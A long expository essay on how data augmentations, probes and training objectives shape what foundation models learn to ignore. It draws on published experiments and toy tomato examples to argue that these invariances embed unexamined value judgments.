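# Value judgments in what foundation models are trained to ignore

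## What does it mean for a model to treat a difference as irrelevant?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Training makes the model respond to some differences between inputs and ignore others. Before the model learns any task, developers influence which differences it will ignore by choosing how to alter the training images, how to split text into units, what the model must predict and which data to leave out. We need to establish what it means for a model to ignore something before we can ask whether those choices are value judgments and whether later training can reverse them.

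A tomato changes colour as it ripens. Supermarket checkout software that tells tomatoes from peppers has good reason to ignore the change, but a sorting line that grades the harvest depends on it. Experts mostly do this grading by hand, and *Fruit Ripeness Classification* (Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues, 2022) surveys the attempts to automate it. Suppose the checkout and the sorting line run on the same image model, which turns pictures of a green tomato and a red one into identical lists of numbers. The checkout still works, but the sorting line can't grade the tomatoes because it receives the same numbers for both.

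The tomato is made up, but a common method of training image models, colour jitter, can produce a model like this. It recolours training pictures at random and turns some of them grey, so that the model learns to recognise objects by shape and texture. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) compares small models trained with and without it. Colour jitter raised accuracy from 41.9% to 59.9% on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 everyday categories, but lowered it from 36.5% to 30.0% on pictures of 102 kinds of flower. With a larger model and larger pictures, however, standard colour jitter did slightly better on flowers, and on fruit and vegetables, than a gentler version that only imitates changes of lighting. The paper suggests that this may be because shape and texture are enough at that resolution.

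### How developers build a model

Engineers call the list of numbers a representation, or embedding, and the part of the model that produces it an encoder. The encoder learns during pretraining, the largest stage of training, which uses broad data and comes before training for any particular task. Much pretraining needs no human labels. A language model can learn by predicting hidden words, and an image model can learn by giving similar representations to two altered copies of one picture (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, 2023). Training on altered copies assumes that the alterations preserve what the picture means. Recolouring a picture of a tomato breaks that assumption for a grower who judges ripeness by colour.

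Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data, such as a few thousand graded tomatoes. If the model will talk to the public, they add alignment training, which is fine-tuning meant to make it helpful and harmless, usually using example answers and human or automated preferences between answers. Many current systems are vision-language models, which give text answers about images and usually consist of an image encoder joined to a language model. In some, developers keep the pretrained encoder unchanged and train only the parts after it.

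### Invariance and equivariance

An encoder f is invariant to a change t, such as recolouring, if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) uses this definition. For example, a toy encoder that outputs two numbers might map a red tomato to (0.82, 0.11). If the encoder is invariant to recolouring, it also maps the same tomato recoloured green to (0.82, 0.11).

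Real networks tend to satisfy the equation only roughly. If a network maps the red tomato to (0.81, 0.12) and a pepper to (0.20, 0.75), the two tomatoes are about 0.014 apart, while the green tomato and the pepper are about 0.89 apart, some sixty times as far. This is approximate invariance, and it comes in degrees. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) reports that stronger colour jitter in training leaves less colour information in the representation. However, even a small change in a classifier's output can change the predicted class, as when the probability that a fruit is ripe falls from 51% to 49% after someone rotates the photograph. For this reason, *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) scores a classifier as highly invariant only if it predicts the same class both times with high confidence.

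An encoder can also record a change in a predictable way, which is called equivariance. Suppose the toy encoder had a third number, so that green tomatoes became (0.82, 0.11, 0.30) and red ones (0.82, 0.11, 0.90), while green and red peppers became (0.20, 0.75, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.75, 0.90). Recolouring from green to red would always add 0.60 to the last number and leave the others unchanged. The sorting line could then use the last number to detect colour, while the checkout ignored it.

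Developers cannot avoid invariance altogether, at least not in a model's final answers. A model that learns from examples applies answers from its training data to new cases, so it must treat some of the differences between them as irrelevant. If a network had to learn to recognise tomatoes separately for each combination of ten positions and ten kinds of light, it would need a hundred examples, while an invariant network would need one. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) builds a theory on the conjecture that invariance to transformations is the key to recognising objects from few examples. The 2022 work on rotation and greyscale, as its title indicates, found that more invariant models also tend to generalise better. A critic of a model therefore has to show that it ignores the wrong differences, not just that it ignores some.

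### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) makes that criticism precise. It uses an oracle, o, that gives the right answer for any input; a human judge can serve as the oracle. Changing x into x* is a nuisance change if o(x) = o(x*), and a semantic change if o(x) ≠ o(x*). Let G stand for some layer of the network, or for its output. The network is excessively invariant where a semantic change leaves G the same, so that o(x) ≠ o(x*) but G(x) = G(x*).

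To find such cases, the researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer has as many numbers as the input picture. The first 1,000 determine which of 1,000 categories the picture is assigned to, and the rest have no effect on the classification. The researchers combined the first 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get a new image. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 categories as the first. An ordinary network, which cannot run backwards, showed the same failure when the researchers searched for matching images step by step.

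The researchers trace much of the fault to the usual training objective, which rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, even if the network ignores the others. In one test they added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures. When the researchers removed the pixel, the network got 73.8% wrong, although the digits were as legible as before, because it had learned the pixel's position and neglected the shapes. A modified objective, which penalises class information left in the numbers not used for classification, cut the error of their reversible network on the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

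A new classifier did even better than the original when trained on the numbers that the original did not use. The information was missing from the part of the network that made the decision but present next to it, which matters for whether the loss is permanent. A claim that a model has erased a difference is therefore incomplete without the layer where this happened.

The definition also does not specify whose answers the oracle gives. The checkout and the sorting line would supply different oracles for the same two tomatoes, so an invariance that is desirable under one would be a fault under the other. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by defining a representation of one property as invariant to a second if it does not vary with the second while the first is held fixed. Anyone applying that test must first say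 which property the representation is supposed to represent.

### Three faults

When people complain that a model "cannot see" a difference, they may mean that it is erased or unused. An erased difference is no longer in the model's representation. An unused difference can still be detected in the representation by a small test classifier, but the model's answers do not reflect it. Unwanted sensitivity is the opposite fault, in which the model reacts to a difference that people think should not matter, as when a sorting line regrades a tomato because somebody replaced the lamp above it.

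| Fault | Does the right answer change? | Does the representation hold the difference? | Does the model's answer reflect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased difference | Yes | No | No |
| Unused difference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unwanted sensitivity | No | Yes | Yes |

A blind spot is any difference that matters for some use or some people and that the model fails to act on, whether its representation loses the difference or keeps it unused. If a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the encoder lost the colour or the language model did not use it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the first problem calls for a better encoder, while the second calls for better use of the existing one.

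### Similarity scores and probes

The quickest way to test whether a model has erased a difference between two inputs is to compare its representations of them directly. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied it to CLIP, a widely used image encoder that learned by matching pictures with their captions. The researchers looked for pairs of pictures that scored above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and wrote 300 questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly, while most vision-language models of the time did worse than random guessing. CLIP appeared to have erased the differences needed to answer the questions.

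Li, Koh and Du (2024) showed in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* that this conclusion went too far. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, uses CLIP's encoder with its weights unchanged. They tested both models on pairs of pictures, asking for each picture which of two captions fits, one with "left" and one with "right". CLIP got both pictures right in 1.9% of pairs and LLaVA in 93.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The cosine score uses one summary vector per picture, but the encoder also produces 576 vectors for small patches of the picture, and LLaVA works from those. When the researchers trained a version of LLaVA on the summary vector alone, it got 8.7% of the pairs right, against 68.9% for a comparable version with the patch vectors.

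Even within a single vector, a high similarity score is weak evidence that the model ignores a difference. The toy tomatoes at (0.82, 0.11) and (0.81, 0.12) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but a classifier could still learn to tell them apart if ripening always shifts the numbers in that direction. The score measures how large a difference is relative to everything else in the representation, and even a small difference may be easy to detect.

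Researchers test legibility with a probe, a small classifier they train on a model's representations, without changing the model, to predict some property of the input. If a probe can grade the ripeness of new tomatoes from their representations, the encoder has kept ripeness. But if the model's own answers still get ripeness wrong, the difference is unused. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found such a case in Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model that had to report how many blocks of each colour made up an object. A probe at the input to its language model recovered every count correctly for 65.0% of the objects, while the model's answers did so for 3.0%.

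Probes go wrong in both directions. A powerful one may learn the task itself and owe little to the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore train the same probe on labels assigned at random, which it can only memorise, and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% would mean very little. The method suits properties of single words, but Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to extend it further. Belinkov also makes the more basic point that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Evidence of use has to come from the model's behaviour.

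A failed probe is even harder to interpret. When a linear probe, the common kind, fails, it shows only that no weighted sum of the numbers at that point in the network reveals the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) rates this as weak evidence that the property is absent. The result can also depend on where in the network the probe is applied. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a picture showed an unusual number of things and the model gave the familiar number instead. In 49.8% of these cases for a smaller Qwen model, and 62.5% for a larger one, a probe partway through the network favoured the true count before later layers came to favour the familiar one. Researchers can at least rule out a weak probe by testing it where it should succeed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) did this with probes that tell altered pictures from unaltered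 ones, and they scored 0.86 to 0.91 on pictures whose alterations did affect the model.

Veikherman and colleagues went further and put bounds on the error. Their probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Some of these findings could be false, because the probe may pick up a stray cue. To account for this, the researchers added noise to the object in question and counted how often the probe then found nothing. They used this as a cautious estimate of how often it finds nothing when the evidence is missing. If a is the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing in the original picture, and b is the share after the noise is added, then at least 1 − a/b of the errors involve unused evidence. This lower bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The result covers questions about colour, material and shape in two fairly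 small models, and it assumes that the noise is a fair stand-in for missing evidence. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about concluding that a model has erased a difference it misses.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis has three parts: early design choices fix a model's invariances, these invariances embed values nobody has examined, and later training cannot undo them. Each part could be false even if the others were true. If models built with the same augmentations or the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units) ended up ignoring different things, those choices would only influence the invariances, not fix them. If developers had compared colour jitter with the alternatives and knew whom it would disadvantage, the invariance would still embed a value, but one they had examined.

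The claim of permanence seems strongest when an encoder that nobody retrains has erased the difference, because later stages that receive only the representation cannot restore what it lacks. But developers can also fine-tune the encoder on pictures that still have their colours, so even an erased difference need not stay erased. The claim seems weakest when the difference is still in the representation but unused, since fine-tuning then only has to train the later stages to use it.

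## How do image augmentations teach a model what to ignore?

A model learns to ignore an alteration, such as recolouring, when the training objective rewards it for giving two altered copies of one picture the same representation. Altering the pictures is not enough without such an objective, because the model could become equivariant to the alteration instead, meaning that its representation changes predictably with it. Of the methods that use this kind of objective, contrastive learning is the easiest to follow step by step. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called SimCLR, and many later methods use similar alterations.

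### Pull and push

Each training step starts with a batch of N pictures. A program randomly alters every picture twice, which gives 2N copies. Two copies of the same picture are a positive pair, which the model should represent alike, and the other 2N − 2 copies serve as negatives. The encoder turns each copy into a list of numbers, the representation h. A small network called the projection head turns h into another list, z, and the loss compares only the z's. After training, developers discard the projection head and use h.

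For copy i and its partner j, the loss is

loss(i, j) = −ln [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every copy k except i, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant called the temperature. A low temperature gives more weight to the negatives most similar to copy i. The loss is close to zero when copy i resembles its partner far more than it resembles anything else in the batch.

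Training changes the network to lower this number. If p is the fraction in the brackets, each update pulls zᵢ towards its partner with strength (1 − p)/τ. It also pushes zᵢ away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share of the sum. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) calls the pull "alignment" and the push "uniformity". Without the push, the network could make partners match perfectly by giving every picture the same representation.

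Training pulls together the model's representations of two copies of the same picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. This favours any feature that stays the same in both copies but differs between pictures. Colour is one such feature unless the augmentations change it between the copies.

### A worked example

Suppose every object has a shape and a colour, each either +1 or −1. One encoder outputs both numbers and another outputs only the shape. For simplicity, similarity is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers), the temperature is 1, and there is a single negative, which always has the opposite shape and a random colour. If s⁺ is the similarity to the partner and s⁻ is the similarity to the negative, the loss is ln(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

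Without recolouring, the two copies of an object are identical. For the encoder that keeps colour, s⁺ is 1 + 1 = 2. The negative always has a different shape but has the same colour half the time. When the colours match, s⁻ is 0 and the loss is 0.127. When they differ, s⁻ is −2 and the loss is 0.018, so the average loss is about 0.073. For the encoder that drops colour, s⁺ is 1, s⁻ is −1 and the loss is always 0.127. Training therefore favours keeping colour, which lowers the average loss by helping to tell the objects apart.

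If we now recolour every copy at random, the partner matches in colour only half the time, so s⁺ is 2 or 0, while s⁻ is still 0 or −2. The four combinations are equally likely and give losses of 0.127, 0.018, 0.693 and 0.127, which average 0.241. The largest loss, 0.693, occurs when the object's own partner differs from it in colour and the negative matches. The encoder that drops colour still has a lower loss of 0.127, so training now favours dropping colour.

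Real training recolours images less thoroughly than this. SimCLR shifts the colours of 80% of copies and limits how far they shift. We can imitate this by assuming that random recolouring affects half the pairs, and by letting the encoder multiply colour by a weight between 0 and 1 instead of only keeping or dropping it.

| Pairs recoloured | Loss with full colour | Loss without colour | Best weight on colour |
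|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.127 | 1 |
| Half | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.56 (loss 0.118) |
| All | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0 |

In this toy world, when half the pairs are recoloured, a model does better in training if it drops colour than if it keeps all of it, and better still if it keeps some. Training removes colour completely only if every pair is recoloured. Otherwise, training weakens the model's representation of colour, but a probe could still detect colour there.

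### The usual alterations

*Towards In-context Scene Understanding* (2023) lists the six alterations that have become standard. For each one, the last column of the table below gives a made-up user for whom it would be a bad idea.

| Alteration | What the program does | Difference that training discounts | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Cuts out a random part and resizes it | Position, size and which part is visible | A robot reaching for a handle |
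| Flip | Mirrors the picture | Left and right | A radiologist checking which side the heart is on |
| Colour jitter | Shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Exact colour and lighting | A grower judging ripeness |
| Greyscale | Removes all colour | Colour of any kind | A birdwatcher |
| Blur | Softens the picture | Fine detail | A textile inspector |
| Solarization | Inverts the bright pixels | Which areas are light and which dark | A program that reads chessboards |

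In SimCLR, a crop covers between 8% and 100% of the picture. The program flips half the copies, turns 20% grey and blurs half. Solarization joined the standard list later. The 2023 version measures brightness from 0 to 1 and replaces any value x that is at least 0.5 with 1 − x.

Developers sometimes state what they want an alteration to achieve. *DeiT III* (2022), which trains classifiers on labelled pictures, uses greyscale and solarization to make the network rely less on colour and more on shape. Often, though, developers reuse alterations from earlier work. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) takes its alterations from earlier papers. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) takes a list that other researchers designed for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and applies it to Google Street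 View pictures. It does reconsider the cropping, because all the street-view pictures have the same dimensions. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) uses crops, flips, brightness and contrast jitter, blur and solarization on images of cells.

The last two projects follow DINO, a method that needs no negatives. A "student" network learns to match a "teacher" network's output on a different crop of the same picture. The teacher is a running average of the student's past versions. *DINOv2* (2023) builds on DINO's code, and *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) adapts DINOv2 to medical scans. The 2025 paper lists the usual augmentations for colour pictures as flipping, blurring, greyscale, solarization and colour jitter, alongside DINOv2's random cropping. Because medical scans have no colours, it replaces the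 colour alterations with contrast changes and several kinds of noise.

*DINOv3* (2025) keeps DINO's loss, takes two large and eight small crops from every picture, and leaves its remaining settings to the published code. It describes features learned this way as "not biased toward any specific supervision or task". That is fair with respect to human labels, since the method uses none, but the method still assumes that a small piece of a picture should have the same summary as the whole. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) describes DINOv2's version of this assumption, in which cropping encourages the model to treat different parts of an image as the same content.

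What a model learns to ignore depends on how strong the augmentations are, as well as which ones are used. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) and SimCLR both use colour jitter, but the former shifts hue by at most 0.03, while SimCLR shifts it by up to 0.2 at full strength. SimCLR's jitter therefore poses a much greater risk to a grower who needs the model to notice differences in colour.

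### Why recolour the pictures at all?

Chen and colleagues recoloured the crops for a practical reason, to stop the network from matching them by colour. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a simple count of colours is enough to tell most photographs apart. Without recolouring, a network could match the crops this way and learn little about what they show.

The researchers trained SimCLR at several strengths of colour distortion, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen representations to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Accuracy rose from 59.6% at one-eighth strength to 63.2% at full strength. When they trained the same kind of network on labelled images instead, the stronger distortion lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. The distortion seems to help SimCLR by making its matching task harder. If ignoring colour in itself helped a model recognise objects,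 labelled training should have improved too.

### How much information disappears?

In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee and colleagues found that stronger colour jitter leaves less colour information in a representation. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on about 105,000 pictures at several strengths of jitter, using SimSiam, another method without negatives. They then estimated how much each representation revealed about its picture's colour histogram. Accuracy on flowers and food fell along with the colour information.

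In another test at the normal jitter strength, a linear probe was trained to identify which of the six possible orders a picture's red, green and blue channels had been put in. It was right 24.7% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 60.5% on a network that had also learned to predict how the cropping and colours of two copies of a picture differed. That network was more accurate on flowers too, at 72.2% against 59.2%. Both networks saw the same jittered pictures, so jitter alone does not explain the loss of colour, and the objective has to reward the network for ignoring colour.

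The paper also explains why methods without negatives have the same effect. SimSiam uses a small predictor network to predict the representation of one altered copy of a picture from that of another. With an optimal predictor, the average loss equals the variance of the representation across altered copies, so lowering the loss makes the representation vary less. Ordinary training on labels has a milder effect of the same kind, because it assigns the same label to every altered copy of a picture.

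Rotation is not one of the standard augmentations, so it is a useful test of what adding one does. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a contrastive model on 100 ImageNet categories, with and without random quarter turns. They then used a linear probe to predict which of four orientations an image was in. Adding rotation cut the probe's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy at recognising objects also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

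Xiao and colleagues conclude that contrastive methods rely on an assumption about which differences will not matter, made before anyone knows the tasks. A model that ignores rotation may suit aerial photographs, which have no natural top, but would be a poor choice for software that turns holiday photos upright. The same augmentation can also improve results for some categories and worsen them for others within a single task.

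In one control, they rotated both copies of a picture by the same angle, so training no longer rewarded the model for ignoring rotation. The probe still reached only 45.5%, and object recognition fell further, to 78.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that changing the mix of training pictures will not easily solve the problem. It also suggests that training the model to match differently rotated copies explains only part of the probe's drop in accuracy.

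What a model appears to ignore also depends on which layer researchers test. Chen and colleagues added rotation to SimCLR's augmentations, then used small networks instead of linear probes to test both h, the encoder's output, and z, the projection head's output. The networks identified the angle 67.6% of the time from h but only 25.6% of the time from z, which is close to chance. Similarly, they detected random noise 99.5% of the time from h and 59.6% from z, where chance is 50%. Because the loss acts directly on z, the head absorbs much of the invariance, and developers discard the head after training. The loss formula alone therefore doesn't show that the finished encoder is blind to rotation.

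### Different tasks need different invariances

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, split the standard augmentations into two groups to test what each does. They trained three copies of ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, on ImageNet with the same contrastive method. The Spatial model used only crops and flips, the Appearance model used only colour jitter, greyscale and blur, and the Default model used all five.

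Each model became less sensitive to the kind of change it had trained on. After a shift of hue, the Appearance model's representations had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, against 0.42 for the Spatial model. After a rotation, which neither had trained on, the similarity was 0.09 for the Appearance model and 0.70 for the Spatial model. The effect carried over to real photographs. The Spatial model's representations changed least when an object turned on a turntable, and the Appearance model's changed least when the exposure changed. Surprisingly, when a spotlight moved around an object, the Spatial model's representations changed less than the Appearance model's, although the Spatial model had never trained on changes of brightness.

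The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear models on their representations for several tasks. For facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, they report R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

| Task | Untrained network | Spatial | Appearance | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 kinds of flower (accuracy) | 21% | 74% | 20% | 83% |
| Objects in 101 categories (accuracy) | 25% | 65% | 57% | 87% |
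| Facial landmarks (R²) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The Spatial model did worse than a network with random weights on landmarks, and the Appearance model did slightly worse than one on flowers. In computer-generated scenes, the Spatial model's representations predicted an object's colour with an R² of 0.93, against 0.56 for the Appearance model, but the Appearance model predicted the object's orientation better. Ericsson and Gouk conclude that no single list of augmentations suits every task, and that the default list suits the recognition benchmarks its designers used.

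However, the flower results do not show that the Appearance model did badly because it ignored colour. The Default model also trained on recoloured pictures, yet it beat the Spatial model, which trained on pictures with their original colours, by 9 points. The Appearance model was also weak on everyday objects, so the lack of cropping may explain much of its failure on flowers. Colour jitter seems to make a model lose some colour information but improve what it learns about everything else, and on flowers the improvement outweighed the loss here. The loss was larger than the improvement in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, which used a smaller network and stronger jitter.

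### Which invariances do models really learn?

The choice of alterations shows what a model's designers intend it to ignore, but the model may learn something else. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, compared two contrastive models, MoCo v2 and PIRL, with a network trained on ImageNet's labels. They collected sets of pictures in which one thing varied, such as how much of an object was hidden or the camera angle. For each kind of object, they found the ten units in each network that responded most consistently across a set, and scored the network on their consistency.

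| What varies | Trained on labels | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the object is hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Camera angle | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Which example of a category it is | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive models did better only when part of the object was hidden. Cropping explains that well, since a crop often shows only part of an object. No standard alteration turns a photograph of the front of a chair into one of its back, so training did less to make the models ignore the camera angle. Contrastive training pushes two different chairs apart because they come from different pictures, while training with labels brings them together, which explains the last row. Colour jitter gave the contrastive models no advantage under coloured light, but every network scored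 so high on that test that the result is weak evidence about the effect of jitter.

Another weakness of cropping is that two crops of one picture can show different objects. If one crop of a living room shows a sofa and the other a dining table, the loss pulls sofas and tables together. Purushwalkam and Gupta suspected that the method works on ImageNet because most of its photographs have one object in the middle. To test this, they trained MoCo v2 on 118,000 pictures of whole scenes and again on 118,000 single objects cut out of such scenes. On pictures of one object, the model trained on cut-outs scored 75.3 (mean average precision, where 100 is perfect) and the one trained on scenes scored 71.9. On whole scenes, the model trained on cut-outs scored 59.6 and the one trained on scenes scored 64.4, perhaps because the latter could use the surroundings as a clue. The effect of cropping therefore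 depends on the pictures as well as the crop, so developers who copy a list of augmentations to a new collection of images may get different invariances from the ones they expected.

A related problem has persisted in much larger models. *DINOv3* reports that during long training, the representations of small patches grew more similar to the summary of the whole picture. The model kept improving at naming what a picture shows, but after about 200,000 training steps it got worse at marking out where each object is. The paper attributes this to the loss that matches whole crops coming to outweigh the loss that works on patches. After a million steps, the team added a third loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. Performance on such local tasks improved markedly within the next 10,000 steps. The damage was therefore reversible, at least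 for developers who had the earlier version and could continue the pretraining.

### Do augmentations work by creating invariance?

According to most of these studies, augmentation works because the model becomes invariant to the alterations, so good alterations are those that leave the right answer unchanged. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) still advises designers to make sure that augmentations preserve the meaning of the concepts involved. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that the invariance explanation cannot be right as it stands, because it conflicts with what developers do.

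Common image augmentations often change the right answer. Shifting the hue can remove the evidence of a bird's species, and shifting the brightness can remove the evidence of the time of day. Yet models trained with both augmentations are still useful for many tasks, including some that use colour.

A useful encoder also cannot be fully invariant to brightness. If an encoder gave every picture the same representation as a slightly brighter version of it, that brighter version would have to share its representation with a still brighter one, and so on until the picture was plain white. Every picture would then have the same representation as a white one, and the encoder would be useless.

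They also object that a developer who wanted a model to ignore colour could turn every picture grey, in training and in use. Developers rarely do so, because they expect some tasks to need colour.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that augmentations work by hiding features some of the time, which they call feature dropout. When one feature makes the matching task easy, the network relies on it and is slow to learn others. Spoiling that feature at random forces the network to learn more of the others, and it can still learn the spoiled feature from the copies where it survives. This explanation generalises the reason Chen and colleagues gave for recolouring.

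To test the idea, the researchers pasted shapes, digits or letters onto small photographs, so that a model could be asked to name either the object in the photograph or the thing pasted on top. They compared the standard SimCLR augmentations with a viewmaker, a network that learns to make the matching task as hard as possible through small changes to the image. The viewmaker often scribbled over the pasted digit or letter until it was hard to recognise, which goes against the usual advice.

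| Pasted on top | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, standard | Pasted item, viewmaker | Pasted item, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5% | 86.2% | – | – |
| Shape | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digit | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Letter | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

Although the viewmaker damaged the digits and letters, models trained with it recognized them better. With digits, it also raised accuracy on the photographs by more than 10 points. Results were similar for recordings of spoken digits over background noise. The model trained with the viewmaker identified 60.8% of the digits and 97.0% of the backgrounds, compared with 53.6% and 47.2% for the better of two standard sets of alterations.

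The researchers also analysed a simple linear model mathematically. Each feature k has a correlation αₖ between the two copies of an example, ranging from 0 if the alteration scrambles the feature to 1 if it leaves the feature unchanged. A feature with a high α is easy to learn, but learning it lowers the loss so much that further training does little to teach the network the other features. Adding noise to the easiest feature lowers its α and can make the network learn the others faster.

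The experiments used a small network and artificial pictures, and the viewmaker is not a standard augmentation, so they are better evidence of what augmentation can do than of what colour jitter does in DINOv3. The argument about brightness does not depend on them, and measurements on ordinary models agree with it. In Ericsson and Gouk's tests, the Default model had trained on crops and blurred copies, but the similarity between its representations of the original and altered images was only 0.19 for cropping and 0.29 for blurring. SimCLR's training had treated coloured and grey copies of an image as a positive pair, yet Chen and colleagues could tell from h which one the model had received 99.3% of the time, where guessing would give 80%.

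This is consistent with the finding that stronger jitter leaves less colour in a representation. In the worked example, recolouring half the pairs reduced the weight on colour to 0.56, which is a real loss but still leaves a good deal of colour in the representation. The experiments behind the jitter finding date from 2020 to 2022, and most used ResNet-50, which has 24 million parameters (adjustable numbers), or the smaller ResNet-18. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, so the effects may not be the same size in it.

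Feature dropout also makes it harder to infer a developer's judgments from their choice of augmentations. A developer who adds colour jitter may think colour is irrelevant, or may think it so informative that the network would otherwise learn little else. The training code is the same in both cases, and either way a grower who uses the model to sort tomatoes loses the colour information.

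## Which classes and groups lose from standard augmentations?

Developers usually choose augmentations by their effect on average accuracy, which can rise while accuracy on some kinds of picture falls. If smaller crops raise accuracy by two points on 950 kinds of object and lower it by ten points on another 50, the average rises by 1.4 points, and a developer who looks only at the average will choose the smaller crops. Several research teams have measured losses like this for kinds of object, but there is much less evidence about groups of people.

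### Losses that the average hides

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet's labelled pictures with random cropping. They varied the smallest crop allowed, from 100% of the picture (no cropping) down to the usual 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

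The losses carried over to a new task. The researchers froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the networks' representations to recognise the 10,000 categories of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random crops to the ImageNet training cut accuracy on one category from 70% to 30%. Developers who choose the crops for a foundation model may never learn of a loss like this, because they don't know which categories its users will care about.

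The researchers attribute the losses to crops that remove the thing the label names. They showed crops of different sizes to six pretrained networks. On average, accuracy held up until less than 30% of the picture was left. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. Suppose a picture x has the label y, and cropping it leaves a piece T(x) for which y is no longer the right answer. Training still uses y as the label for T(x), so a network that fits its training data perfectly gives the wrong answer for T(x). A single crop setting therefore gives some classes many more mislabelled examples than others.

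To see how common the problem was, Balestriero and colleagues tested each of the 1,000 classes for evidence that cropping had failed to raise its accuracy. At 95% confidence, they found it for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, but for only 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt, both newer kinds of network. A test at this level can give false alarms for up to 5% of classes, so the results at 99% confidence are more informative. At that level, ResNet-50's share was still 2.6%, more than chance would explain, but the transformer's 0.7% could be chance.

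Like cropping, weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small) can reduce accuracy on some classes, even though it does not alter the pictures. It failed to raise accuracy on 30.3% of classes with ResNet-50 and 78.8% with ConvNeXt, at 95% confidence. Any setting that developers tune for average accuracy can have this effect, so a loss on one class does not show that its pictures were unsuited to the augmentation.

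The average also understates how much the choice of limit matters to individual classes. With the usual 8% limit, a standard ResNet-50 scored 77.14%, and the best single limit, 10%, raised this only to 77.29%. Using the best limit for each class separately would give 79.37%. No single network achieved that figure, and choosing the best result for each class after the fact inflates it somewhat, but it suggests that the best crop size varies a good deal between classes.

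### How much of the loss is real?

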